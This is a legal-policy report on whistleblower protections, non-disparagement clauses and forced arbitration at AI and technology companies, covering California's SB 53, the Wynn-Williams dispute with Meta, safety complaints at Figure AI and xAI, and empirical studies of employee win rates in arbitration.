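The whistleblower sections do not mention arbitration. They refer to a "civil action" and a "court", and Joan could argue that these words entitle her to a public trial, but she would almost certainly lose. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that similar words in a federal statute did not override the FAA, and a state statute cannot override it. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it.

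Joan might still get one brief public hearing. California lets a party to an arbitration agreement ask a court for temporary relief if the arbitrator's award might otherwise come too late to be effective. If she asked for reinstatement on that ground, both sides would have to explain the firing to a judge before the rest of the case went to an arbitrator.

Large frontier developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting process, update the reporting employee monthly on the investigation, and share reports quarterly with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. Greenberg Traurig's summary *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says companies must notify all employees of their rights, but the statute requires this only for covered employees.

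SB 53 exempts reports that reach the attorney general from California's public records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised, combined information about them each year. This information may show how many people reported something, but it cannot identify an employee or reveal a trade secret.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the internal channel and the duty to tell employees their rights, but judged the law inadequate overall. The definition of a covered employee is the easiest part to criticise, because people sometimes notice a danger when it isn't their job to look for it. Other employees keep their rights under section 1102.5, including the right to report a violation of SB 53, but they cannot rely on that section when they report a danger that breaks no law. In mid-2026 the codified text,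 *California § 1107.1* (2025), still had its original wording.

### Two engineers who settle

Suppose Andre Coleman and Ruth Adler work for the same large AI developer in San Francisco. Andre reports that his manager has been racially harassing a colleague, and the company fires Andre. Ruth runs the company's biological-risk tests. She tells the head of safety that a new model has failed one, and that releasing it would violate the company's published framework. The company releases the model and fires her too.

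Andre complains to the Civil Rights Department and then sues. Ruth sues under SB 53 and section 1102.5. Both have lawyers, and both settle before a judge rules on anything. The company gives them the same form, with four clauses about what they may say.

It is fairly clear that the company cannot make Andre keep the facts secret, because his claim is a type listed in section 1001 and he filed it in court.

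Ruth's claim is not on that list. Her best argument is that section 12964.5 covers her settlement as an "agreement related to an employee's separation from employment". The exception for negotiated settlements doesn't apply to her, because it is limited to FEHA claims and she never had one. The company would reply that her agreement settles a lawsuit, while the law was aimed at severance forms, and that releasing a model to the public is not an act "in the workplace". The wording favours Ruth on whether the agreement is covered, since her lawsuit was about her separation, but the workplace argument is harder for her to answer, and she could not be sure of winning.

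The company might also argue that SB 53 no longer protects Ruth's reports, because its definition of a covered employee, unlike section 12964.5, does not mention former employees. A court would have good reason to reject this argument. The legislature directed that SB 53 be read liberally, and if the argument succeeded, a company could remove an employee's protection by firing them.

| Clause | Listener | Andre | Ruth |
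|---|---|---|---|
| "Employee will not discuss the events behind this dispute." | Press | May speak. Section 1001 voids the clause. | Uncertain. She may speak if section 12964.5 applies and she reasonably believes the release was unlawful. |
| | Regulator | May speak. | May report the danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, and a suspected violation of law to any government agency. |
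| | Colleague | May speak. | As with the press, unless the colleague has authority to investigate the release. |
| "Employee will not disclose the settlement amount." | Press or colleague | Must keep it secret. | Must keep it secret. |
| | Regulator | May disclose it if the agency legally requires it. | Same as Andre. |
| "Employee will not disparage the Company." | Press or colleague | May describe the harassment and retaliation. May not add that the company's products are poor. | May state the facts of the release only if section 12964.5 applies. May not criticise the company in general. |
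| | Regulator | May report in critical terms. | May report in critical terms. |
| "Employee will not disclose confidential technical information." | Press or colleague | Must keep it secret. His harassment claim does not depend on it. | Should not disclose trade secrets, such as the test questions. May have an argument for the bare fact that the model failed. |
| | Regulator | May disclose it in confidence to report a suspected violation. | May disclose the test results in confidence for the same purpose. |

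If a reporter called them both, Andre could describe what the manager said, when Andre reported it and how the company responded. Ruth would have to decide whether even saying "the model failed the test and they released it anyway" was worth the risk of a lawsuit. She could still give regulators her full account, though the people who use the model might never hear any of it.

Ruth would be in a stronger position if she had signed an ordinary severance agreement on her last day, because the company could not argue that the document settled a lawsuit. Andre's position would hardly change if he had not yet complained to anyone, because section 12964.5 would protect him instead of section 1001. But he had complained internally, so if a lawyer negotiated his exit before he filed with an agency or a court, he could be left without the protection of either section.

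### Employees who work outside California

Both engineers work in San Francisco. A colleague doing the same job from another state may not have the same rights, even if her contract says California law applies.

Pejman Saberin worked remotely from Utah for Alation, a software company headquartered in California. In October 2023 police arrested him in Florida as he returned from a holiday, and Alation fired him after his release. The criminal case against him was dismissed the following March. He claimed that Alation had violated two California laws that restrict employers' use of arrest records. An arbitrator decided that the laws did not protect him, and on July 30, 2026 the California Court of Appeal agreed.

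Mayer Brown's *Does California Employment Law Follow Workers Across State Lines?* (2026) explains that the court presumed that California statutes apply only within the state. One of Saberin's contracts chose California law, but the court held that the chosen law included this presumption. It then looked at where the company had acted and found that two executives had made the decision while both were in Illinois. One of them normally worked in California, and a human resources employee there had given some input, but neither fact was enough to overcome the presumption.

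*Saberin* concerned arrest records, and California courts consider each statute separately. Mayer Brown points out that whistleblower laws may have a different geographic reach. An engineer who reported a danger at a California lab from her home in Seattle could argue that SB 53 is about what the company does with its models, wherever its employees live. Her case would be stronger if executives in San Francisco had decided to fire her. If they had made the decision in New York, the company could cite *Saberin* against her.

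## Tech and AI company disputes that became public

Outsiders know of only a few retaliation disputes at technology companies, usually because someone sued, wrote a book or leaked a contract. Sarah Wynn-Williams's dispute with Meta is the most fully documented. She worked in public policy rather than AI, but Meta is a major AI developer, and it has used a severance agreement and an arbitration clause against her. Three other disputes involve AI more directly: safety complaints at xAI and at the robot maker Figure AI, and a lawsuit that accuses Meta of using AI to pick disabled workers for layoffs.

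### What Wynn-Williams signed in 2017

Wynn-Williams joined Facebook (now Meta) in July 2011 and became its director of global public policy. In *Complaint*, the filing that opened her federal lawsuit, Wynn-Williams (2026) alleges that her supervisor, Joel Kaplan, sexually harassed her over several years. She says she discouraged an investigation because she feared retaliation. In February 2017, Kaplan gave her the lowest performance rating of her six years there, a year after she had received the highest rating available to her.

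The company investigated Kaplan anyway, and she began collecting documents and the names of witnesses. In July 2017 the company told her it had cleared him. By her account, its head employment lawyer said investigators would still consider whatever she sent. The same lawyer fired her on August 24, before she had sent anything.

Meta says it fired Wynn-Williams for "poor performance and toxic behavior" and that its investigation found her allegations misleading and unfounded. In an open letter in May 2025, the lawyer wrote that she made the allegations only after learning that the company could no longer ignore her performance. No court or arbitrator is known to have decided which account is right.

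Two weeks after the firing, Wynn-Williams signed a severance agreement. Its terms would normally have stayed private, but she quotes or describes several of them in her complaint:

- She would make no "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff, its products or her departure.
- Facebook would make no such public or internal statements about her.
- Disputes over the agreement, and over the claims she was releasing, would go to arbitration under American Arbitration Association (AAA) rules.
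- She would take no money from any claim that a government agency brought on her behalf.
- Facebook would reimburse her approved business expenses.

Meta told a judge in August 2026 that she had agreed to arbitrate when she accepted $780,000, according to *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026). This is the core of Meta's case, and it is a serious argument. She knew what had happened to her and what she had seen at the company when she took a large sum in exchange for promises that included silence.

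The former Meta employee's own complaint places her non-disparagement promise in the 2017 severance agreement, but Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, says she signed it when she joined the company. That would mean she promised silence about events that had not yet happened.

Wynn-Williams argues that she signed under duress. She was still being treated for complications from a childbirth that had nearly killed her, and she needed the company's health coverage for herself and two small children. When Facebook fired her, she lost 13,167 unvested shares, which she now values at about $8 million. She had also paid more than $329,000 in work expenses herself, including hotel rooms for Mark Zuckerberg, and could seek reimbursement only if she signed. She says Facebook then reimbursed $18,369.72 and refused the remaining $310,953.19.

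Her best argument is probably the one about the expenses. She would have lost the unvested shares whether or not she signed, and an employer may offer new money in exchange for silence. But if Facebook already owed her the expenses, it was using her own money to pressure her to sign, much as OpenAI's exit agreements used equity that employees had already earned. She also argues that Facebook broke the agreement first by refusing to pay, which released her from it.

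### An award made without hearing her

The public heard nothing of this for more than seven years. In April 2024 Wynn-Williams sent the SEC a 78-page report, and that December she signed a contract with Macmillan to publish a memoir, *Careless People*. She accuses Facebook of offering the Chinese government access to user data to enter the Chinese market, targeting advertisements at teenagers when they felt worthless, and neglecting hate speech in Myanmar. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the book "a mix of old claims and false accusations about our executives".

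Macmillan announced the book on March 5, 2025, six days before its American release. Meta's lawyers wrote to the publisher the next day, suggesting that the book might be defamatory. On March 7 Meta filed for arbitration against Wynn-Williams, Macmillan and its imprint Flatiron, asking for an emergency order to stop publication.

An emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing on March 11 without Wynn-Williams. She alleges that Meta sent notice only to a defunct email address from its old employment records, although it also had the personal address she had used to discuss her severance. She says Meta's lawyers emailed the award to that personal address the day they won it, and that a process server brought it to her London home the next day. The emails are in a private arbitration file, so outsiders cannot readily check them or their dates.

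Gowen found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without emergency relief, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported from a copy of the ruling that Meta itself published. He could not stop the book, because the publishers had never signed the severance agreement. His interim award applied to Wynn-Williams and people she controls. It ordered her:

- not to make the kind of comments the severance agreement forbade, whether or not she believed them true;
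- to stop promoting the book, on a tour or otherwise;
- to stop publishing or distributing it, as far as she could;
- not to repeat or amplify her earlier critical comments;
- to retract those comments wherever she could.

Stone incorrectly wrote that the ruling "affirms" that a "false and defamatory book should never have been published". The order covered true statements as well as false ones, and according to Wynn-Williams it contained no findings about the book's contents. Meta had not filed a defamation claim by the time she sued in June 2026. Such a claim would have let her defend the book as true.

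Facebook had promised not to disparage Wynn-Williams either, and Stone's remark about "toxic behavior" was critical of her. Meta could argue that she broke the agreement first by writing the book. But the interim award restrained only her, so Meta could explain publicly why it had fired her, while she could not safely reply.

She asked Gowen to lift the award on March 18. He refused on March 31 and suggested that she could not hold even informal discussions with legislators in the United States and Europe, because they might repeat the book's statements to the public. Nine days later she testified before a U.S. Senate subcommittee. Meta declined to comment on whether it would seek sanctions over the testimony.

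### The dispute over "promoting" a book

The two sides paused the arbitration to try mediation, but it did not end the dispute. Meanwhile, *Careless People* reached number one on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Wynn-Williams says she turned down hundreds of invitations to speak about the book but continued to speak on subjects such as AI and digital warfare, after telling the organisers that she could not mention Meta or the book.

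In March 2026 Meta accused her of "flagrant violations", pointing out that other people at these events had mentioned the book or held up a copy, and that publicity for some had shown its cover. One of Meta's lawyers had attended an event and taken photographs. Meta asked the arbitrator now handling the case to fine her $1,500 for each alleged violation and to make her pay its legal fees and hand over any income from the events.

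Those fines would add to what Meta was already claiming in the arbitration. Meta wanted $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, further damages, and Wynn-Williams's proceeds from book sales linked to the breaches. At $50,000 each, sixteen breaches would cost her more than the $780,000 she had received. She describes the total as "untold millions of dollars" that she does not have.

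At a conference on April 22, the arbitrator did not rule on the sanctions request. By her account, he said she had probably violated the award if she chose to appear somewhere when she knew, or should have known, that the book would be on sale there or that her presence would encourage sales. Her lawyers objected that airports and grocery shops also sell the book, and asked whether she could safely attend a literary festival in Wales. The arbitrator declined to give more detailed guidance.

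On May 31 she sat on a panel at that event, the Hay Festival, but did not speak. The organisers had agreed not to sell her book. Meta asked for additional sanctions anyway, arguing that the other panellists were known critics of the company and that the controversy had increased the book's sales.

Meta had a point about the publicity. Wynn-Williams concedes that her silence was partly a protest, and appearing silently on a stage attracts more attention than staying at home. But if sitting silently on a panel counts as promotion, almost any public appearance probably does too. The severance agreement restricted what she could say about Meta, but in her view, Meta was now using the award to restrict where she could go and with whom she could appear.

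### Why her lawsuit failed

Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in San Francisco on June 25, 2026. In the accompanying *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she asked the judge to throw out the award and halt the arbitration.

The First Amendment restrains only the government, and Meta and the arbitrator are private. Her free speech argument therefore relied on the FAA, which lets a court vacate an award if, among other grounds, the arbitrator exceeded his powers. She argued that an arbitrator does so by granting an order that no court could lawfully make, in this case a ban on speech before anyone had decided whether the law protected it.

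This argument seems weak against the ban on disparaging comments, which repeats her own promise almost word for word. It is stronger against the ban on promotion, because the non-disparagement clause does not mention promoting a book, and an author can promote one in an interview without criticising her former employer.

She also relied on the EFAA, the exception for sexual harassment disputes, which covers only arbitration agreements signed before the dispute arose. The dates were a problem because the harassment she describes ended by 2017, before she signed the severance agreement and years before the EFAA became law in 2022. So she argued that the relevant dispute was over her speech, which began in 2025, and that it related to sexual harassment because the book describes it. That solves the problem with the dates but weakens the connection to harassment, because Meta claimed she had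 broken a promise, and much of the book is about other things.

Wynn-Williams also based an argument on the company's own statements. In 2018 Facebook announced that it would no longer force employees to arbitrate sexual harassment claims. In 2022 Meta's board told shareholders that the company did not require staff to sign employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop them discussing workplace conduct. Wynn-Williams had helped organise the shareholder resolution the board was answering, and she says she relied on both statements when she decided to publish. As she quotes or describes them, neither statement released anyone from an agreement already signed, whereas OpenAI did so for most of its former employees in 2024.

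Her complaint also challenged individual clauses. She argued that the waiver of money from government claims could deprive her of a whistleblower award and so violated SEC Rule 21F-17. The SEC has made similar findings against other companies. She also relied on California's Government Code § 12964.5, but that protection took effect more than four years after she signed. She cited a July 2024 labour board decision against Meta as well. Federal labour law excludes most supervisors, which probably explains why she repeatedly says that, despite her title of director, she needed approval from above to hire staff or spend money.

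The court rejected the former Facebook executive's challenge to arbitration on September 4, 2026. The judge found that she had waived the challenge by "thoroughly" participating in the arbitration for over a year before suing (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*).

Wynn-Williams had objected to arbitration in the spring of 2025, but then agreed to a pause for mediation and later argued about sanctions before the arbitrator. An employee in her position may lose the arbitration by default if she ignores it, but she may lose her chance to go to court if she takes part in the hope of persuading the arbitrator. Objecting in court early is safer, but it costs money when a lost job or a cancelled book tour has reduced her income.

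The Ninth Circuit let Ding Ding, the drug company executive, leave an arbitration after about a year, but she had only recently learned that her firing might have been connected to her sex. Wynn-Williams knew about the harassment from the start. The broad reading of the EFAA in *Holland-Thielen v. SpaceX*, decided two months after Wynn-Williams lost, might have helped her show that her dispute related to harassment, but it would not by itself excuse her delay.

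The arbitrator had planned a full hearing for October 2026, where he would also address the sanctions and her objections. No result appears to be public. The award was evidently still in force on November 26, when Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell Lecture in London and had to avoid discussing her own book directly, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*. On December 4, Wilkins still described her as under the order.

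*Emily Maitlis's diary* (Maitlis, 2026) gives a sympathetic account of the lecture. Maitlis, a journalist who had interviewed Wynn-Williams when the book came out, writes that Meta is silencing Wynn-Williams instead of arguing with her. Meta has done both, through Stone's posts and the open letter. Maitlis's stronger point is that employees at Anthropic, Google and Meta who have signed a confidentiality clause and learn something that frightens them now have a public example of what a company may do if they speak.

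Wynn-Williams lost in court, but her lawsuit made many details of the arbitration public. The complaint describes Meta's letters to the arbitrator, his remarks at a private conference and the amounts Meta is demanding. Almost all of this information comes from her side, but she quotes the severance clauses and the award at length, and anyone can check her quotations from the award against the copy Meta posted.

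### Safety complaints at Figure AI and xAI

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a California company that builds humanoid robots. He sued in federal court in November 2025, alleging that the company had fired him two months earlier, days after his most direct written safety warnings. CNBC reported his allegations at the time. He said he had told the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

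Gruendel also alleged that he prepared a safety plan that Figure showed to two prospective investors, and that the company gutted the plan the same month the funding round closed. He thought this might amount to fraud. Figure answered that it had dismissed him for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court.

These allegations are unusually specific for a safety dispute. An engineer can look for the mark on a refrigerator door or measure how hard a robot's arm strikes, and the investors know what plan they saw. Joan Keller, the hypothetical safety engineer, said only that a test was too short, which is harder to check because it depends on what a longer test might have found. But outsiders cannot inspect Figure's robots or read the plan unless the case makes that evidence public.

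A plaintiff named Kim sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, under state law in June 2026. Kim claims to have reported safety concerns inside the company.

It is unclear whether Kim signed an arbitration agreement with either company, or whether either has asked a judge to enforce one. Kim's complaint does not mention an agreement, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because a plaintiff who wants to stay in court has no reason to bring one up and the employer has to produce it. SpaceX told a court in the *Soileau* case that it requires every employee to sign one.

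If Kim has an arbitration agreement, state-law claims about safety would do little to keep the dispute out of arbitration. Kim could still argue that the agreement was unconscionable, as Craig Stoker did successfully against Blue Origin. The same is true of any state-law claims Gruendel has. Gruendel may have signed an arbitration agreement even though Figure promised to answer him "in court", since a company's spokesperson may use that phrase before its lawyers have decided what to file.

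### The Meta layoffs

Twenty-six Meta employees went to court in 2026, but they could ask only for temporary relief because their claims were going to arbitration.

*US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) describes what appears to be their case. The former employees alleged that Meta had used AI to select disabled workers disproportionately for layoffs, and they sought an order to keep their jobs and benefits while they pursued the claim. On August 24, Judge William Orrick said they would probably not get it. The record so far had not persuaded him that they were likely to win, and he thought their claims probably belonged in arbitration.

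His doubts were about the evidence the employees had at that stage, and he did not find that Meta's selection was fair. To show that an AI system selected disabled workers disproportionately, the employees would need to know which workers it selected, which it did not, and what information it used, and Meta has most of that.

The employees had asked for an independent audit of the layoff decisions, and Orrick said they could pursue that request in arbitration. An arbitrator might well order the audit, which would provide useful evidence about how a large AI company used AI on its own staff. However, the results could stay with the parties and the arbitrator, in which case the public would know about the accusation and the judge's early doubts about it, but not the auditors' findings.

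### How the disputes reached the public

Gruendel and Kim made their allegations public simply by filing in court, as Joan did. Their complaints will stay public even if an arbitrator takes over, but the public record may then end with the company's first denial.

Disputes leave a longer public record when a statute exempts them from forced arbitration. Attaullah Baig's case against Meta has stayed in court under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so outsiders can read each amended complaint and the judge's reasons for rejecting or accepting it. The EFAA also kept the eight engineers' claims in *Holland-Thielen* in court. Because Congress exempted complaints about securities disclosures and sexual harassment from forced arbitration, someone who reads only these cases might think that technology employees mostly complain about those subjects.

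Employees who try to use an exception to mandatory arbitration can also fail. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025) describes retaliation claims that a former Meta manager brought in New York. A federal judge sent them to arbitration in September 2025 because the manager, who had reported sex bias, had not adequately alleged sexual harassment. The judge required allegations of conduct that was sexual in nature. If two employees allege retaliation for reporting how the same company treats women, one may therefore get a public hearing while the other has to arbitrate.

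Challenges to arbitration awards become public later and often reveal less. *Ex-Tesla Worker Tells 9th Circ. That Arbitration Was Flawed* (Gurrieri, 2026) describes an April 2026 hearing at which a Black former Tesla employee argued that the company's arbitration win over his race discrimination claims should not stand because of how the process was run. By then the argument was about procedure rather than discrimination. Employees who won and were paid also have little reason to bring such challenges, so they are mostly missing from these records.

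Wynn-Williams's challenge revealed much more, mainly because she filed a long complaint with her motion while the arbitration was still going on.

Companies can publish awards themselves, as Meta did with the order it won against Wynn-Williams. A company that loses has no reason to publish the award and can try to make confidentiality part of any settlement. The awards companies publish are therefore a poor guide to how arbitrators usually rule.

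The leaked OpenAI documents that Vox published in 2024 showed terms the company had used for many departing employees, including people who never brought a claim. Individual lawsuits do not reveal how widely such terms are used. The documents did not show whether OpenAI had retaliated against any particular person, or how many people had stayed silent because of the terms.

### What case reports leave out

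A complaint is one side's account, written by lawyers to persuade a judge to let the case continue. Wynn-Williams, Gruendel and Kim may all be telling the truth, but nobody has yet tested most of their allegations in a public hearing. The companies' answers are just as hard to judge. Meta and Figure both blamed poor performance, an explanation an employer would give whether it had dismissed a weak employee or punished a whistleblower. Performance reviews and internal messages might settle the matter, but outsiders have seen few of them.

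The people who sue are also unusual in that they have found a lawyer, can withstand being known in their industry for suing an employer, and have often lost too much already for a settlement offer to satisfy them. Wynn-Williams also had a publisher and a bestselling book. An engineer who needs a visa or another job in the same small field has more reason to accept the money and leave quietly.

Counting these cases therefore cannot show how often AI companies retaliate, or whether Meta does so more than its competitors. Meta appears in several of them, but it is very large and its disputes attract reporters. A smaller lab might have no public cases because it treats its employees well, or because they all signed agreements that keep disputes private.

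Facebook fired Wynn-Williams in August 2017. If she had kept the promises she signed two weeks later, nobody outside the company would know about the dispute.

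## How many employees are bound and how arbitrated claims end

To find out how many employees have to arbitrate and how often they win, researchers have surveyed employers, collected contracts from court files and analysed case data from arbitration providers. Nearly all of this work concerns American employers in general rather than AI companies.

### How many employees have to arbitrate

The best-known estimate comes from the Economic Policy Institute's *The growing use of mandatory arbitration*, by Alexander Colvin, a professor of conflict resolution at Cornell. Between March and July 2017, he surveyed the managers who handle hiring at private workplaces with 50 or more employees. Of the 1,530 workplaces surveyed, 627 gave complete answers to the main questions. Mandatory arbitration was in place at 53.9 per cent of workplaces and applied to 56.2 per cent of the non-union employees in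 the sample. Most of these employers required a signature, but a few had only announced that arbitration was now company policy.

Colvin applied the 56.2 per cent to the whole private non-union workforce and estimated that 60.1 million American workers could no longer take their employment claims to court. That is probably somewhat too high, because he had not surveyed workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, and in his sample the smaller employers used arbitration less. Even so, arbitration had become far more common than in 1992, when a survey found arbitration procedures at only 2.1 per cent of companies.

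Colvin asked managers because employees often don't know what they have signed. In a survey of nearly 2,000 workers by Penn State University and the advocacy group Lift Our Voices, 39 per cent said they had a mandatory arbitration agreement (Above the Law, 2025). Some of the others had probably signed one and forgotten.

AI labs resemble the employers that use arbitration most. Colvin found that 67.4 per cent of employers in California and 67.7 per cent of companies with 5,000 or more employees required it. The share was 59.1 per cent in the information industry and 58.9 per cent where the typical employee had a college degree, though chance could explain why these two figures differ from the average.

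*Forced Arbitration in the Fortune 500* (Horton, 2025) is a newer count based on the contracts themselves. Horton searched court filings for motions to compel arbitration, which usually attach the agreement, and then checked websites and securities filings. He found that 53 per cent of the 500 largest American companies required at least some non-union workers to arbitrate. This is probably an undercount, because if an employer has never had to enforce its clause in court, the clause may not appear in any of these sources. But a company counts even if its clause covers only one group of workers, as he estimates about a tenth of the employment agreements do. More than half of the employment clauses he could date were from before 2018, so some companies may have dropped theirs since.

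Horton also found that 78 per cent of the 582 clauses he collected from employment and consumer contracts let the arbitrator decide whether a dispute has to be arbitrated. If Joan Keller's agreement had such a clause, she might have to argue to an arbitrator, rather than a judge, that the agreement was unconscionable.

### What technology companies gave up

On November 1, 2018, about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual misconduct. Their demands included an end to forced arbitration. A week later Google made arbitration optional for individual sexual harassment and assault claims. Facebook did the same for sexual harassment claims the next day, and Airbnb and eBay soon followed. Microsoft and Uber had already made similar changes.

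These companies gave up very little that would help an engineer fired over a safety complaint. The EFAA has since made their 2018 promises largely redundant, even for the people those promises were meant to help.

After continued pressure from employees, Google announced in February 2019 that from March 21 it would no longer require its employees to arbitrate any dispute, including retaliation claims and class actions. It did not reopen settled claims, and the outside firms that supplied many of its temporary workers could keep their own arbitration clauses.

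What outsiders can tell about the main AI labs in 2026 is uneven:

- **Meta** still uses arbitration agreements for at least some employees, as the 2026 layoffs case showed.
- **xAI** belongs to SpaceX, which requires its employees to sign an arbitration agreement. It is unclear whether xAI's engineers have signed the same one, especially those it hired before the acquisition.
- **Google DeepMind** has its headquarters in London. British law generally voids an agreement that stops an employee from going to an employment tribunal, unless it settles an existing claim. Its American employees may benefit from Google's 2019 policy, if that policy still stands and covers them.
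- **OpenAI** and **Anthropic** may or may not require arbitration. The 2024 controversies over their contracts were about silence and equity, and did not settle this question.

Anthropic's planned stock listing may not show how many of its employees are bound by arbitration agreements, because companies that go public generally have to file their top executives' contracts but not the forms that ordinary engineers sign.

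### How often employees win

In an earlier paper, *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011), Colvin analysed 3,945 cases that the AAA opened and closed between 2003 and 2007, all under procedures the employer had written. About 59 per cent settled, and 1,213 ended in an award. Employees won 21.4 per cent of those 1,213 cases, counting any award of money, however small, as a win. Half of the winners received $36,500 or less.

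He compared this with older studies of trials, in which employees won more often and received several times as much. The closest comparison for a fired whistleblower is a sample of 117 California wrongful discharge trials, of which employees won 59 per cent. Wrongful discharge includes firing someone for reporting illegal conduct. Arbitration had two advantages. Cases that reached an award took about a year, roughly half as long as cases that went to trial, and the employer almost always paid the arbitrator.

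Higher-paid employees won more often. Those earning under $100,000 won 22.7 per cent of their cases, and those earning between $100,000 and $250,000 won 31.4 per cent. Those earning more than $250,000 won 42.9 per cent, but this group had only 14 cases. An AI engineer might therefore expect better odds than the overall figure suggests, although most of the decided cases had no salary information.

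*Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States* (Colvin and Gough, 2015) extended earlier research to 11 years and 2,802 awards. The employee win rate was 19.1 per cent, as reported in *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration* (Estlund, 2018). Employees without a lawyer settled less often, won less often and received less when they won.

Researchers working for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, reached the opposite conclusion. *Fairer, Faster, Better III* (Pham and Donovan, 2022) compared 25,743 employment arbitrations at the AAA and JAMS with 167,198 employment lawsuits in federal court, all of which ended between 2014 and 2021. In cases that employees started and that ended in a decision, employees won 37.7 per cent in arbitration and 10.8 per cent in court. Their awards were also larger in arbitration.

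An earlier edition of the study had reported similar results. Pincus (2019) cited its award figures to Congress in *Statement of Andrew J. Pincus*, and Garcia describes the criticism it drew in *New Report Comparing Arbitration and Litigation in Employment Disputes Sparks Backlash*. The claim that arbitration is faster was much weaker by 2022. Employees who won waited an average of 659 days in arbitration and 715 in court, but the median wait was longer in arbitration, at 623 days compared with 578 in court.

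| Study | Cases | Employee win rate | Median award to winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colvin | AAA awards, 2003–07 | 21.4% | $36,500 |
| Colvin and Gough | AAA awards, 2003–13 | 19.1% | – |
| Pham and Donovan | AAA and JAMS awards, 2014–21 | 37.7% | $142,332 |
| Pham and Donovan | Decided federal lawsuits, 2014–21 | 10.8% | $68,956 |
| Trials cited by Colvin | Federal discrimination trials, 1999–2000 | 36.4% | $176,426 |
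| Trials cited by Colvin | California discharge trials, 1998–99 | 59% | $355,843 |

*The trial awards are in 2005 dollars.*

### How both results can be right

The two camps count different court cases. Colvin counted trials, while Pham and Donovan counted 25,068 decided federal lawsuits. That is far too many to be trials alone, so they must have included cases that judges decided on written motions, which employers usually win. A weak claim that a judge would reject on paper is more likely to get a hearing in arbitration, where it then counts as a loss for the employee.

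Suppose 100 employees sue, 100 others take identical claims to arbitration, and 70 in each group settle. In court, a judge rejects 24 of the remaining claims on written motions and six go to trial, where employees win three. In arbitration, all 30 remaining claims get a hearing and employees win six. A critic of arbitration can say that employees win 50 per cent of trials but only 20 per cent of arbitrations. A defender can use the same cases to say that employees win only 10 per cent of decided lawsuits, counting those rejected on motions, compared with 20 per cent of decided arbitrations.

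The choice of court matters too. Pham and Donovan looked only at federal courts, but many employees prefer state courts, and Estlund notes that employees' lawyers in California rarely file in federal court if they can avoid it. Colvin's trial figures are old and come from small samples, and he warned that he might be "comparing apples and oranges". Estreicher, Heise and Sherwyn, who are more sympathetic to arbitration, found a win rate of 22.4 per cent in more recent data in *Evaluating Employment Arbitration* (2018), close to Colvin's. The higher rate in the Chamber's study may partly reflect an unusual year, since the number of awards in employee-initiated cases more than tripled between 2020 and 2021 and the mix of cases may have changed.

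Settlements matter far more than awards because they end most cases, but neither camp knows much about them. In the Chamber's data, 75 per cent of employment arbitrations and 71 per cent of lawsuits settled. Only 8 per cent of arbitrations and 15 per cent of lawsuits ended in a decision. If the published win rates held for all decided cases, about three in every 100 employees would win an award in arbitration and about two would win in court. An employee choosing between the two would mainly want to know which leads to a better settlement, but the amounts are usually confidential.

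It is hard to tell from these studies whether Joan would do better before an arbitrator or a jury. If her evidence was strong enough to get her to trial, she would probably prefer the jury, because trial awards have been much larger. If her claim was weak on paper, arbitration might at least get her a hearing.

### Employers that arbitrate often

Employers that arbitrate repeatedly do better than those that do it once. In Colvin's data, employees won 31.6 per cent of cases against employers that appeared only once and 16.9 per cent against those that appeared more often. The average award, counting losses as zero, was $40,546 in the first group and $16,134 in the second.

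Large companies' better results in arbitration do not prove that arbitrators are biased. These companies can afford better lawyers and learn how arbitration works. They may also treat employees more fairly, or settle strong claims through an internal complaint process and arbitrate only the weak ones.

To separate these explanations from bias, Colvin looked at cases where an arbitrator had handled more than one dispute for the same employer. Among employers that arbitrated repeatedly, employees won 12 per cent of these cases and 18.6 per cent of the others. Company size and better personnel policies can't easily explain that gap, since both groups of cases involved repeat employers. Arbitrators may have favoured a client that could hire them again, or employers may have learned which arbitrators tended to rule for them. Colvin and Gough found the same pattern over the longer period.

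Estlund cites a 2015 New York Times investigation in which more than three dozen arbitrators described feeling beholden to companies. Those interviews make the first explanation more plausible, but they do not show how many arbitrators let that feeling affect their decisions.

A company also keeps what it learns from each case, while employees who bring later claims usually start without that knowledge. In Reuters' *Meta Employees' Lawsuit Shows That if AI Fires You, Proving It is the Hard Part* (2026), Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents workers, says that someone who proves in arbitration that a company's AI system discriminates has "no way of sharing that information with other employees".

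### The claims nobody files

Estlund, a law professor at New York University, argues that win rates are a side issue because most employees who have to arbitrate never file a claim. She compared the number of arbitrations in 2016 with the number she would expect if those employees filed claims as often as employees who could go to court.

Estlund began with the 2,879 employment cases that the AAA received that year under employers' procedures. Surveys suggested that the AAA handled about half of all such arbitrations, so she doubled the figure. Twice 2,879 is 5,758, but she gives 5,126, which is twice the annual average for 2012 to 2016. The slip makes little difference to the result.

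For the court side, she added up three numbers:

- about 26,300 federal employment lawsuits, after removing an estimated share for government employees;
- about 195,000 lawsuits in state courts;
- about 350,000 people in group lawsuits over wages, on the assumption that 7,000 such suits covered 50 people each.

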